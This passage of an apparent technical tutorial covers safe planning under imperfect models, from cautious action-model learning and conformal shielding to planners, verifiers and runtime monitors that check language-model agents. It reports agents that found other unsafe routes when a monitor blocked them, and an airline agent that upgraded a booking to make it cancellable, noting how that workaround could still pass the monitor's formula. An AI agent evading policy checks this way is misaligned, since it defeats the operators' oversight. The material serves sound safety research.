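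The proof also assumes the belief update is exact, although the particles are only a sample. If the robot has a one in a thousand chance of being next to a cliff, 500 independent particles will all miss that possibility about 61 per cent of the time. When they do, the planner will accept a move that takes the robot over the edge, even with δ = 1.

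## Wrong models and imperfect observation

On the robot's map, the move from B to C has exactly one outcome. Suppose someone has mopped the floor there, and on a wet floor the robot always slides to A. In the previous section, the planner could choose the lift because the model included such a slip as a possible outcome, but here the model omits it.

The planner returns S-B-C-D-G. A verified validator accepts this plan, and a lower-bound certificate confirms that it is optimal. Both results are correct for the model. The robot drives to B, sets off for C and ends up in A, where it can no longer deliver. If P is closed and the robot can't stop, it then enters X.

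An executor that compares each new state with the plan, as PLANEX did, would detect the error one move too late. A software agent has the same problem if it has an incorrect description of what one of its tools does.

### Why optimization favours model errors

The model leaves out the slip, so the route through C looks better than it is. A planner that chooses the best route according to the model therefore runs into the wet floor every time, whereas one that chose randomly among the permitted routes would do so only sometimes.

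This can happen even if the model is right on average. Suppose ten routes each have a true cost of 10, and the model's estimate for each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The planner picks a route with an estimate of 9 unless all ten estimates are too high, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. The chosen route therefore almost always costs more than the model predicts. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

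A model that omits a real passage does less harm than one that includes a nonexistent shortcut, because the model's optimal plan uses the shortcut. Considering more plans makes the problem worse, because the search is more likely to find one that depends on an error. Filtering doesn't help either, because it removes only plans that break a constraint in the model.

### Learning a cautious model

A designer can instead build the model from records of what has worked. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider an agent that has no description of its actions and can't risk a failed attempt. It has only trajectories, which list every state and action in a successful run. A person could have driven the robot in those runs.

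For each action, the learner applies two rules:

- The preconditions are all the facts that were true before every observed use.
- The effects are all the facts that some observed use made true when they had been false before it.

The learned model leaves out any action that nobody has used. Suppose the records describe the robot's location, the floor and the load. The table shows the learner's steps for each observed use of the move from B to C.

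| Observed use | Floor | Load | Conditions learned so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | parcel | at B, floor dry, parcel on board |
| 2 | dry | none | at B, floor dry |
| 3 to 100 | dry | sometimes a parcel | at B, floor dry |

The second use shows that the move doesn't require a parcel. No record shows the move on a wet floor, so the learner keeps the condition that the floor is dry. The planner therefore can't use the route through C on a wet day. If people have ridden the lift on both wet and dry days, it returns the lift route instead.

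**Theorem.** If the learned model permits an action in a state, the action is applicable in that state in the real system and leads to the same next state. Every plan that reaches the goal in the learned model therefore reaches it in the real system.

**Proof.** The action's real preconditions held in every observed use, so they are all among the learned conditions. The action is therefore applicable whenever the learned model permits it.

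For the next state, suppose the action really sets a variable x to the value v. If some observed use began with a different value, x changed in that use, so the learner recorded the effect. Otherwise every observed use began with x = v. In that case x = v is a learned condition, so x already has the value v, and the model is right to leave it unchanged. If the action doesn't affect x, no record shows it changing x, and the model leaves x unchanged too. Applying this argument to each action in turn proves the claim about plans. ∎

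Since the real states match the predicted ones, a plan that avoids X in the learned model also avoids it in the building. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason for calling such models safe, since ordinary safety constraints enforced by the planner will still hold during execution.

Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, prove that no safe model consistent with the same records can permit more. If a fact was true before every observed use of an action, it might be a real precondition, so ignoring it would be risky. The robot's records are consistent with wet floors being either harmless or harmful.

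### When the theorem fails

The theorem assumes that every action has one outcome and that the recorded variables include everything the outcome depends on. If the records don't mention the floor, the learner's only condition for the move is that the robot is at B. The model then permits the move on any day, and the robot slips.

The records must also be free of errors. Suppose a sensor reports a wet floor on a dry day and the robot reaches C. The learner concludes that the floor doesn't matter and drops the condition. If each entry has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a thousand entries have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one error, and more data makes such a mistake more likely. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) extends the approach to numeric quantities, and its definition of safety also assumes that the learning process introduces no numerical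 errors.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) describes a learner that can detect some of these failures. It keeps track of every model that fits the records. If none is left, either the records contain an error or the learner can't represent the real action. When the floor isn't recorded, the learner can't detect the problem until the robot slips, but one slip is enough, because the same move from the same recorded state has then led to both C and A. The false report of a wet floor goes undetected because many models still fit the records.

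Another assumption is that an action's effects don't depend on the circumstances. Suppose the robot slips only if the floor is wet and it is carrying a parcel. In the records, the robot reached C on a wet floor without a parcel and on a dry floor with one. The original learner drops both conditions and permits the move on a wet floor with a parcel.

Mordoch and colleagues handle such cases with an algorithm called Conditional-SAM. For each possible effect, it lists every combination of up to n facts that might trigger it. It crosses out a combination if the action was observed when those facts held and the effect did not occur. With n = 2, the two records leave two combinations that might cause a slip: wet with a parcel, and dry without one. The model therefore forbids the move in both situations. The second ban is unnecessary, and one more record would remove it. With n = 1, the algorithm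 crosses out every fact, and the model again permits the slip. The designer therefore has to know how many facts a trigger can involve. The method also assumes that each effect of an action has only one trigger.

They prove that for any learner guaranteed to return a safe model, the number of runs needed to solve most tasks grows exponentially with n. For 20 yes/no facts, there are 760 possible two-fact triggers and 496,128 possible five-fact triggers. One run can rule out many of them, but the learner can't permit an action in a situation where a trigger remains possible.

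### How many runs it takes

The safety theorem holds for any number of records. More records only increase the number of tasks that the planner can solve.

Stern and Juba assume that the recorded runs and the future tasks come from the same probability distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model is then good enough to solve at least a share 1 − ε of the solvable tasks, provided that the number of runs is at least

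(2 |A| ln d / ε) × (|V| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, |V| is the number of variables, and d is the largest number of values a variable can have. The robot's map has ten moves, counting the one from P to itself. It has two variables, the location and the floor, and d is 8. For ε = δ = 5 per cent, the formula gives about 8,850 runs.

(The proof allows d possible preconditions per variable. There are d + 1, because a precondition can leave the variable out, so the constant should be slightly larger in general. For the robot, 8,850 runs are still enough.)

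This is a large number for a map with eight locations, but it covers the worst possible distribution. Juba and colleagues' method needs fewer runs because it learns one rule for each action template, such as "move from ?from to ?to". For a small delivery problem with three templates, their bound is 324 runs at the same 5 per cent levels, however many trucks and packages there are. In tests on twelve benchmark domains, the learner found the real model from at most two runs.

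A shared rule is valid only if all the moves it covers work the same way. If only the passage from B to C is slippery, and no recorded fact distinguishes it from the others, the learner may permit that move because of what it observed elsewhere on the map.

### Solvable tasks that look unsolvable

If the floor is wet and nobody has recorded a lift ride, the planner reports that no plan exists, although the lift works. Such errors can make up a large share of the planner's "no plan" reports even if ε is small. Suppose 90 per cent of tasks are solvable and the planner misses 5 per cent of those. Out of 1,000 tasks, it reports no plan for 100 that are unsolvable and 45 that are solvable, so 31 per cent of these reports are wrong. Reducing that share to 5 per cent would require an ε of about 0.6 per cent and, by the formula, more than eight times as many runs.

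Aineto and Scala's method can tell some of these cases apart because it produces two models: a cautious one that permits only what every model fitting the records permits, and an optimistic one that permits whatever at least one of them permits. Any plan found with the cautious model will work. If even the optimistic model has no plan, the task is unsolvable. If only the optimistic model has a plan, the records are not enough to determine whether the task is solvable. On the wet day without a recorded lift ride, the planner would find a possible plan through C and could report the answer as unknown instead of reporting the task as impossible.

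Records of failed attempts narrow the optimistic model, because they show which facts an action requires. With enough records of both kinds, the two models converge to the real one, but someone has to make the failed attempts.

### Correcting the plan while acting

Other methods let the agent discover errors itself. CMAX, which Vemula and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps a list of the moves that the model got wrong instead of repairing the model.

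1. Search for a cheapest plan, giving every move on the list a very high cost.
2. Carry out the first move of the plan.
3. If the resulting state isn't the one the model predicted, add the move to the list.
4. Repeat until the robot reaches the goal.

Suppose the robot can drive back from A to S at a cost of 1, and the floor between B and C is wet. The robot drives to B, tries to reach C and slides to A. CMAX puts the move on the list. The lowest-cost plan from A is now to return to S, drive to B and take the lift. The robot delivers the parcel after five moves at a total cost of 9, compared with 6 if it had known about the floor.

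The guarantee requires that the model always contain a route from the robot's current position to the goal that avoids the moves on the list. The model must be finite, and every real move must have one outcome. Suppose the model has n states and is wrong about w moves. An optimal plan has fewer than n moves. The robot either completes each plan or discovers a wrong move, which can happen at most w times. It therefore reaches the goal in fewer than n(w + 1) moves. For the robot, this limit is 16.

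This argument assumes that each search is complete. Vemula and colleagues also prove that a robot with time for only a limited search before each move reaches the goal if it updates its heuristic values as LRTA\* does. For large state spaces, they penalize the same action in nearby states, so the robot doesn't have to repeat the mistake in each of them.

CMAX was tested on a simulated robot pushing an object across a surface and on a real PR2 robot. In one task the PR2 moved an object whose mass was wrong in the model, and in another it planned as if all seven joints of its arm worked, although one didn't. CMAX completed such tasks without first learning a correct model of the object or the arm.

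Avoiding every mispredicted move can be wasteful, and it fails if the only route to the goal uses one. CMAX++, from 2021, instead records where each such move actually led and estimates the remaining cost from there, so later plans can include the move if it is useful. Over repeated attempts at the same task, the cost converges to the optimum if the original model never overestimates the remaining cost. In simulation, CMAX++ outperformed the other methods tested on a driving task with the wrong friction in the model and on a pick-and-place task with an object of unknown mass. An adaptive version behaves like CMAX in early attempts and relies more on recorded experience later.

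On the robot's original map, where all moves are one-way, CMAX fails at the first slip. It correctly records that the move from B to C is wrong, but no route leads from A to G. The condition for the guarantee held until the robot made that move. If the wet floor sent the robot into X, CMAX would learn about the danger by violating the constraint. CMAX is therefore suitable only where the agent can recover from every mistake it might make while learning.

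Methods that explore deliberately face the same risk. In *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026), an agent chooses the actions about which its candidate models disagree most. For the delivery robot, the most informative experiment would be to drive from B to C on a wet floor. The method tolerates noisy observations, and its learned models solved substantially more tasks on six benchmark domains than those learned by the comparison methods.

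### Planning with beliefs

Even with a correct model, the robot may not know where it is. Suppose the model gives the slip from B to C a 5 per cent probability, and a camera correctly distinguishes A from C nine times out of ten.

If the camera reports C after the move, the probability that the robot is at A falls to 0.6 per cent. If the camera reports A, the probability rises only to 32 per cent, because slips are rarer than camera errors. Driving straight on takes the robot to D from C, but to X from A, so a second look may be worthwhile. If the first report was A and the camera's errors are independent, a second report of A raises the probability to 81 per cent, and a report of C brings it back to 5 per cent.

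A planner can handle this by searching over beliefs, as in the tree search of the previous section. The plan can then include moves made only to gather information. But each reading can produce a new belief, so a model with a few states can lead to infinitely many beliefs.

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every finite model with partial observation whether some policy reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold. The corresponding question about avoiding forbidden states is also undecidable, so no search can answer either question in every case, however long it runs.

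Their proof uses probabilistic automata, machines with finitely many states that read a word one letter at a time and choose each next state at random. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it accepts some word with a probability above a given threshold. An agent that observes nothing has to follow a fixed sequence of actions, which corresponds to the word. An algorithm for the planning problem would therefore also solve the automata problem.

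Some restricted versions are decidable. If the number of steps is limited, the planner has only finitely many policies to compare. If the agent must avoid X with certainty, the exact probabilities don't matter, and the planner only has to track which states the agent could be in. Eight locations have 255 non-empty subsets, so the search is finite.

A planner can also check a policy with finite memory, because the policy and the model together form a finite Markov chain whose probabilities can be computed. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) samples possible runs to choose good actions, learns a finite policy from those choices, and then calculates the policy's probability of staying safe from this Markov chain. Sampling errors don't affect the accuracy of this calculation. But because the general problem is undecidable, such a method can't always establish that no safe policy exists.

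### Conformal shielding

The camera example assumed that the designer knows how often the camera is wrong in each state. For a neural network that interprets images, nobody has a precise model of how the images arise or why the network misreads them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses conformal prediction, which turns the network's single guess into a set of possible states.

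The method requires calibration images that the network has not seen in training, each labelled with the true state. In a standard version, each image's score is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state. Scarbro and colleagues set aside 825 images. With that number and a target of 95 per cent, the threshold is the 785th-lowest score. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score is no higher than the threshold.

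If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to have any of the 826 possible ranks. The chance that the true state is in the set is therefore at least 785/826, or just over 95 per cent. This bound holds even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate, although a poor network produces larger sets.

The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. If the delivery robot's set is {A, C}, the shield forbids driving straight on, because that would take the robot into X from A. If no action is acceptable in all the states, the robot is stuck.

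The 95 per cent is an average over images like those used for calibration. If 5 per cent of those images show wet floors and the network misreads all of them, the average can still be 95 per cent. On a wet day the set might then never contain the true state. The average also applies to one image at a time. If misses are independent, the chance that the set contains the true state at every one of 30 steps is only about 21 per cent.

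The abstract says the shield results in local safety, meaning that after each action there is very probably still a policy that keeps the risk low, but the paper doesn't prove this. Scarbro and colleagues explain that the proof would be straightforward if the calibration data came from the shielded agent's own runs. But the shield changes which states the agent visits, and therefore which images it sees. They suggest repeatedly collecting new data with the shielded agent and recalibrating, but leave to future work whether this would establish the guarantee.

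They do prove a bound for agents with perfect perception. If the shield permits only actions after which the lowest achievable risk within its planning horizon is at most λ, the probability of entering an unsafe state within k steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ

This assumes that the agent starts in a safe state and never gets stuck. The smallest λ in the experiments was 0.1. Over 30 steps, this gives a bound of 96 per cent, which rules out very little.

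The experiments used a small simulated robot in place of an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The network had to distinguish 15 combinations of position and heading. Scarbro and colleagues measured its errors on test images and used a model checker to calculate the probabilities that the robot would fail, get stuck or continue successfully.

The robot was generally less likely to fail with conformal prediction than with a shield that trusted the network's single guess. With a target of 95 per cent, it was also more likely to succeed. With targets of 99 and 99.5 per cent, it failed less often but got stuck so often that it was less likely to succeed than without conformal prediction. These figures are for a model in which the network's errors depend only on the robot's current state. If glare or a dirty lens causes the same error many times in a row, the real probabilities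 could be different.

### Distilling a planner into a policy

A belief-space planner has to update its belief and replan while the robot is running, which takes considerable engineering. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) runs the planner only in a simulator, before deployment, and trains a neural network to imitate it. The network then chooses actions directly from images, without the planner or an explicit belief.

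They tested this on a game called Scavenger. The agent searches several rooms for a hint that shows which of three floor markers is correct. It must not hit a wall, choose before it knows the answer, or choose the wrong marker. The agent can't undo a choice, so it has to find the hint first.

Two changes to the training helped. The first gave extra weight to the moments when the planner switched to a new action, because the network tended to predict that the current action would continue. The second ran the network in the simulator during training. If the network succeeded with a run at most 10 per cent longer than the planner's, its own run became a training example; otherwise, the planner's run was used.

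The distilled policy succeeded in more than 90 per cent of episodes, while agents trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in at most 5 per cent. One of those agents found the hint nearly every time but never learned to use it. The distilled policy had been trained on floor plans with three to six rooms, and it performed worse on larger ones.

| Rooms | Success rate over 50 episodes |
|---|---|
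| 8 | 80% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 18 | 36% |

The abstract's figure of over 75 per cent for larger floor plans matches only the eight-room result. Christoffersen and colleagues trained each method only once, so another run could give different results.

The planner is provably complete for search problems in which the hidden facts don't change, observations are free of errors, and the planner can always continue from wherever the agent is. Each new plan must either settle the question or check possibilities that together had a probability of at least q at the start. A plan that fails to find the answer then rules out at least a share q of the original possibilities. For the planner in the experiments, q is 1/6, so the proof allows at most seven rounds of planning.

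This argument no longer holds if the camera sometimes fails to detect the hint, because the planner then can't rule out places it has already searched. It also fails if a one-way door cuts the agent off from the remaining rooms.

This guarantee does not carry over to the distilled policy. The planner's training examples follow its rule against choosing too early, under the planner's own model, but the network only imitates those examples and can break the rule in a new situation. The policy has only a measured success rate on particular kinds of floor plan, and Christoffersen and colleagues leave a formal certificate for it to future work. A shield could block a premature choice, but it would need to check whether the agent had seen the hint, and the distilled policy keeps no explicit belief that would show this.

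## Language-model agents that act under checked plans

A language model that handles airline bookings or plans repairs often chooses well, but nobody can prove that its next action will be allowed. Many designers therefore let the language model only propose actions, and leave the decision to a planner, verifier or monitor whose behaviour they can reason about.

Suppose someone tells the delivery robot to take a parcel to G and keep out of X, and a language model suggests S-A-X-G. The designer can put the guarantee in one of three places:

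- A classical planner does the search. The language model only translates the instruction into a goal and a constraint, and the search returns S-B-C-D-G.
- A verifier checks the proposed plan. It rejects S-A-X-G at the second move, and the language model has to try again.
- A monitor checks each action just before it happens. Like the shields described earlier, it blocks the move into X only once the robot is already in the dead end A.

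### A planner does the search

LLM+P, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an example of the first design. A language model translates a planning problem into PDDL, and a classical planner solves it. The plan is correct for the PDDL problem, but that problem is not guaranteed to match the one the user described.

A planner for a software agent can't know what a tool will return before the agent has called it. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) address this by having the planner use the names of values instead of the values themselves. A program converts the agent's catalogue of tools into PDDL, with each tool's required inputs as preconditions and its outputs as effects. A state might record that some latitude is available, but not which city it belongs to. The language model lists the results the user wants from the request, and each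 result becomes a goal.

In their example, a user wants Monday's forecast for both Paris and Nice, and Tuesday's forecast for Nice alone. The planner returns five actions: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. The plan still needs a lookup for Nice's coordinates and another for Tuesday's date. While the agent carries out the plan, a language model proposes these two lookups, and a program accepts them only if the rest of the plan would still work.

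Every sequence of calls that this program permits corresponds to a valid plan in the PDDL model. So if the search runs out of states without finding a plan, no permitted sequence of calls can fulfil the request. The system reports this separately from reaching its limit of 2,048 expansions, so users can tell whether the request is impossible or the search stopped early. However, the proof covers only the catalogue as compiled. If a tool returns a latitude under a name that the program doesn't recognize, the system may report that a feasible request is impossible. Shrestha and colleagues haven't measured how often this error occurs.

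The guarantee also doesn't cover whether a forecast is for the right city. Another language model checks for such mistakes after the call, which is too late if the call sent a message to the wrong person.

In tests with three language models on four benchmarks, the system scored between 5.1 and 28.9 points higher than an ordinary tool-calling agent. When Shrestha and colleagues had a language model write the plans instead of using search, scores fell by 4.4 to 16.8 points with the two weaker models, but by at most 4.8 points with GPT-5 mini, which did slightly better without the search on one measure. A classical planner may therefore add little to a stronger model's success rate, but without an exhaustive search the system can't prove that a request is impossible.

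### A verifier checks the plan

A verifier can check a plan as soon as it is complete, without waiting for the language model's final answer, and waiting is risky because the model may change a valid plan before it answers. In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined what reasoning models write before they answer. In the lift domain Miconic, a 32-billion-parameter model failed on 32 of 100 problems. In 27 of those, it had worked out a valid plan and then changed it.

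SafeInferCom therefore checks plans while the model is still reasoning. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the system pauses it and has it write down the plan implied by its reasoning so far, which the validator VAL then checks. If the plan is valid, the system stops the model and returns the plan. If the plan breaks a rule, the model receives the error message and continues. If the same error appears at three checks in a row, the system tells the model to rethink its approach. If the plan breaks no rule but doesn't reach the goal yet, the model continues without correction.

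The table gives the share of 500 planning problems solved. "With retries" means the system could start again up to twice if it ended without a valid plan.

| Model size | Model alone | SafeInferCom | SafeInferCom with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.4% | 14.2% | 19.6% |
| 14 billion | 54.8% | 78.2% | 90.8% |
| 32 billion | 82.8% | 93.2% | 98.4% |

Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 500 problems. With an accurate PDDL model and problems of this size, using the language model only makes the result worse. Xu and colleagues see more use for their method where a checker exists but no ready-made planner does, such as in VirtualHome, a household simulator. There, the method raised the largest model's success rate from 34 to 52 per cent, or to 61 per cent with retries.

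Checking plans makes the system sound but not complete. The language model may repeat the same mistake until it runs out of time, so a plan may exist even if the model fails to find one. The guarantee also depends on the description the verifier receives. In a demonstration with a robot arm, a vision model turned a photograph of some blocks into the initial state. If it had misread the photograph, the verifier, VAL, could have approved a plan for a different arrangement of blocks.

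### Soteria and the cancelled flight

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a verifier with a monitor for agents that act by calling software tools. It uses two kinds of rules. A tool contract covers a single call and consists of a precondition, which must be true of the inputs, and a postcondition, which the tool guarantees will be true of the result. A policy specification covers the order of calls and the flow of data between them.

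For example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't yet flown any part of the trip. As a condition on the record of calls, this becomes:

for every call cancel(r) at step i, there is a call no_flight_flown(r) at some step j < i, with the result "true"

The language model has to write its plan as a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the procedure and whose edges are steps from one stage to the next. Most of these steps are tool calls. An edge can have a guard, a condition that must hold before the agent may take that step. Guards can depend on the results of earlier calls, so the plan is closer to a policy than to a fixed sequence of actions.

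Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123, and the airline also requires that the booking be at most 24 hours old. The language model proposes this plan, given here in a shortened notation:

```
LOOKUP:  resv = get_reservation("RES123"); go to AGE
AGE:     hrs = hours_since(resv.booked); go to RULES
RULES:   if hrs <= 24 go to CANCEL, else go to NOT_PERMITTED
CANCEL:  cancel("RES123"); go to DONE
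```

Before the agent calls any tool, the program verifier Dafny makes three checks on the plan. For each stage, it uses a formula K that describes everything that could be true when the agent gets there, based on the guards and postconditions along the way.

**Tool contracts.** At every tool call, K and the guard together must imply the tool's precondition.

**Progress.** K must be satisfiable, since otherwise the agent could never reach that stage. K must also imply that at least one of the outgoing guards is true. The plan above passes. If its guards had been hrs < 24 and hrs > 24, a booking exactly 24 hours old would have satisfied neither and left the agent stuck, so the verifier would have rejected the plan.

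To check policy compliance, the verifier keeps an imaginary log for each path through the plan, recording the calls in order, their inputs and results, and the source of each value. The log must satisfy every policy specification at every end state. Here the plan fails because the path to DONE contains a cancellation but no call to no_flight_flown.

The language model receives the name of the broken rule and can retry up to eight times. A correct plan adds a stage after LOOKUP that calls no_flight_flown and goes to NOT_PERMITTED unless the result is "true".

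Soteria rejects plans with loops, so an agent that follows a verified plan reaches an end state as long as the tools respond. This progress check doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches its goal, because the end state can be NOT_PERMITTED. The check also rejects any plan that retries a step until it works, as a strong cyclic policy would. All three checks rely on the contracts being accurate. If the real cancellation tool also deletes the customer's other bookings and its contract omits this, the verifier can't detect the problem.

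Longer requests need longer plans, which language models often get wrong. Soteria therefore keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds, and the verifier treats each one like a tool with a contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

### Checking every call

The executor is also a language model, and it may not follow the plan. Soteria's monitor therefore checks each call before it runs. It adds the proposed call to the record of calls so far and tests whether the resulting sequence would break any rule. If the agent tries to cancel RES123 straight after looking it up, the monitor finds no earlier call to no_flight_flown, blocks the cancellation and returns the reason. The agent can then make the missing call and try again.

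The guarantee for monitored calls is like the filtering theorem, with real calls in place of search steps. If every call passes through the monitor, no sequence of calls can break a rule that the monitor can evaluate before the call runs, whichever model proposed the calls. Some rules depend on a call's result, and the monitor can finish checking those only after the call.

The agent also sees the plan as a list of remaining steps, and Soteria removes branches from it as results arrive. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, only NOT_PERMITTED remains. The agent may still make other permitted calls, such as looking up a second reservation. A strict mode allows only the steps in the plan, so it would block that lookup.

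Monitors can't enforce every kind of rule. In one of the benchmarks, an agent that writes a file must then read it back to check it. A monitor can block the write, but it can't make the agent read the file back. Soteria's verifier accepts a plan only if it includes the read, and the monitor checks for missing steps when the task ends. But if the file server fails just after the write, the agent breaks the rule and neither check can prevent it.

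Blocking can also leave an agent without a way to finish its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls this the verifier tax. In the study the term comes from, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that handled customer transactions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Soteria's verified plans are meant to reduce this problem by giving a blocked agent a permitted way to continue.

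### Reading Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon that involve files, documents and a command line. They compared it with an agent that had no guardrails and with three existing guardrail systems. Conformance, the share of tasks without a rule violation, was 100 per cent for Soteria with every model on every benchmark, while no other method exceeded 93 per cent.

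The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models. The last two columns each use whichever other method did best.

| Benchmark | Soteria | Best other method, tasks with violations excluded | Best other method, violations ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 88.0% | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Retail | 90.4% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Toolathlon | 18.6% | 11.6% | 30.2% |

The airline and retail gains are large even without counting violations. In the retail tasks, the unguarded agent often collected all the information it needed but then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change. When a plan specified the next step, the agent made the change.

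On Toolathlon, Soteria completed 8 of the 43 tasks. The unguarded agent completed 13 by the benchmark's own scoring, but 5 when tasks with violations are excluded. The benchmark's scoring doesn't penalize an agent for failing to read a file back, so whether Soteria did better depends on how much such extra rules matter.

He and colleagues tested the two models in the table on the airline tasks, adding one component at a time to see which was responsible.

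| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| With verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

With verified plans alone, agents still committed violations in 20 per cent of tasks with one model and 42 per cent with the other. With GPT-5.4-mini, nearly all plans passed verification once sub-plans were available, so most of the remaining violations probably occurred because the agent didn't follow its plan. The monitor provides the hard guarantee, and the plan mainly helps the agent finish the task.

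The 100 per cent figure is also less informative than it looks, because the monitor blocks calls that would break certain formulas and the evaluation counts violations of the same formulas. A correctly written monitor therefore has to score 100 per cent on rules that it can check before a call. The comparison with AgentSpec, another monitor, depends partly on how well He and colleagues could express their rules in AgentSpec's simpler format.

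Most of the success rates come from a single run per task, but He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec's was 48.0 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria's clear advantage in that test was in conformance, where AgentSpec averaged 91.2 per cent.

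Repeated planning also raises costs. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without guardrails, because Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer replies. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria cost less than half as much as the unguarded agent.

### Translating rules into specifications

All of these systems depend on translating written rules or requests into a formal language. Language models usually produce well-formed formulas, but these can have the wrong meaning. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

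A careless translation of the rule that the robot may enter G only after a scan at C might be "if the robot scans at C, it eventually enters G". This formula is syntactically valid and mentions the right places and action, but it permits the lift route, on which the robot never scans. A verifier would approve that route with a correct proof that it satisfies the formula, even though the route breaks the original rule.

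For Soteria, a language model drafted the specifications, and He and colleagues compared them with the written policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. While auditing their results, they found that they had still encoded some rules wrongly and left others out, and they corrected these. Conformance therefore means agreement with their own formulas, which they revised after seeing how the agents behaved.

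One of their examples suggests that gaps remain. An unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues say the policy doesn't permit this workaround, but their eligibility formula accepts a cancellation if an earlier lookup showed business class. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and then cancelled it would satisfy the formula.

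### Irreversible actions under any planner

Sometimes nobody can verify the plan in advance. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, a language model plans repairs and deliveries for a rover at a lunar base, and the executor treats every proposal as untrusted. The executor keeps its own list of facts, each marked true, false or undecided. People confirm a few of these facts in advance, and only measurements can decide the rest. The base's inventory and the language model's claims have no effect on the list.

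The rover may take a reversible action unless it knows that one of the action's preconditions is false. As described earlier, it may take an irreversible action only if it knows that all the preconditions are true. If some are undecided, the executor first schedules the set of measurements that would settle them using the fewest resources.

The guarantee for irreversible actions has two assumptions:

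- Frame assumption: an action changes only the facts listed as its effects. Outside events can change only a declared set of facts, such as whether a unit has power. The rover reads those facts immediately before each action, and they don't change between the reading and the start of the action.
- Sensing assumption: whenever a measurement gives a definite answer, the answer is correct. A check on the effects of an action may also be inconclusive.

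**Theorem.** If both assumptions hold and the facts supplied at the start are true, then the preconditions of every irreversible action are true when the rover starts it, whatever the planner proposes and whatever the inventory contains.

**Proof.** The list is correct at the start. A definite measurement enters a true value, and an inconclusive one enters "undecided", which can't be wrong. By the frame assumption, a fact that isn't among an action's effects stays the same in the world, as it does on the list, unless it belongs to the declared set, and the rover has just read those facts. The list is therefore correct at every check. Since the executor starts an irreversible action only if the list marks all its preconditions as true, they are true. ∎

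Permission from Earth is one of these preconditions. In one mission, the rover can complete a repair only by removing a module from a powered unit, which permanently damages a connector. The removal requires permission, and the rover can find out whether it has permission only by asking.

In 58 simulated runs, the language model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times, and the experimenters inserted four more such proposals. The executor withheld all 23 until it had made the necessary checks or had to stop. Under a looser rule that permits any action whose preconditions aren't known to be false, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, 8 of which had a false precondition.

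The sensing assumption isn't quite true even in the simulator. Of 5,537 sensed values, 0.72 per cent were wrong, as were 0.26 per cent of the definite judgments about whether an action had worked. In separate trials with artificial errors, the rover took no irreversible action on a false precondition in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2 per cent. At 5 per cent, it took such an action in 2 of 1,000 trials. The artificial errors were independent, but low sunlight at the lunar pole could make a camera misread the same label repeatedly.

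The frame assumption failed more visibly. In the model, picking up and putting down an object are reversible, but the rover dropped objects in 10 of 196 such actions. It cannot pick anything up from the ground, so in five runs a drop made the mission impossible. None of these drops counts as a hazardous action, because the term covers only actions the designer classed as irreversible.

The theorem also protects only against dangers that appear in the preconditions. All moves on the delivery robot's map are one-way, so the move from S to A is irreversible, but the move's only precondition is that the robot is at S. The executor would confirm this and let the robot drive into a dead end.

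The theorem guaranteeing that the agent reaches its goal assumes much more. The planner must always find a valid plan if one exists, actions and measurements must succeed with some minimum probability, and the task must stay solvable throughout. Nobody can prove that a language model meets the planner requirement. The evidence that the rover reaches its goals is therefore experimental, and it completed 20 of 21 simulated runs on missions with unforeseen faults or obstacles.

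### When someone tampers with the inputs

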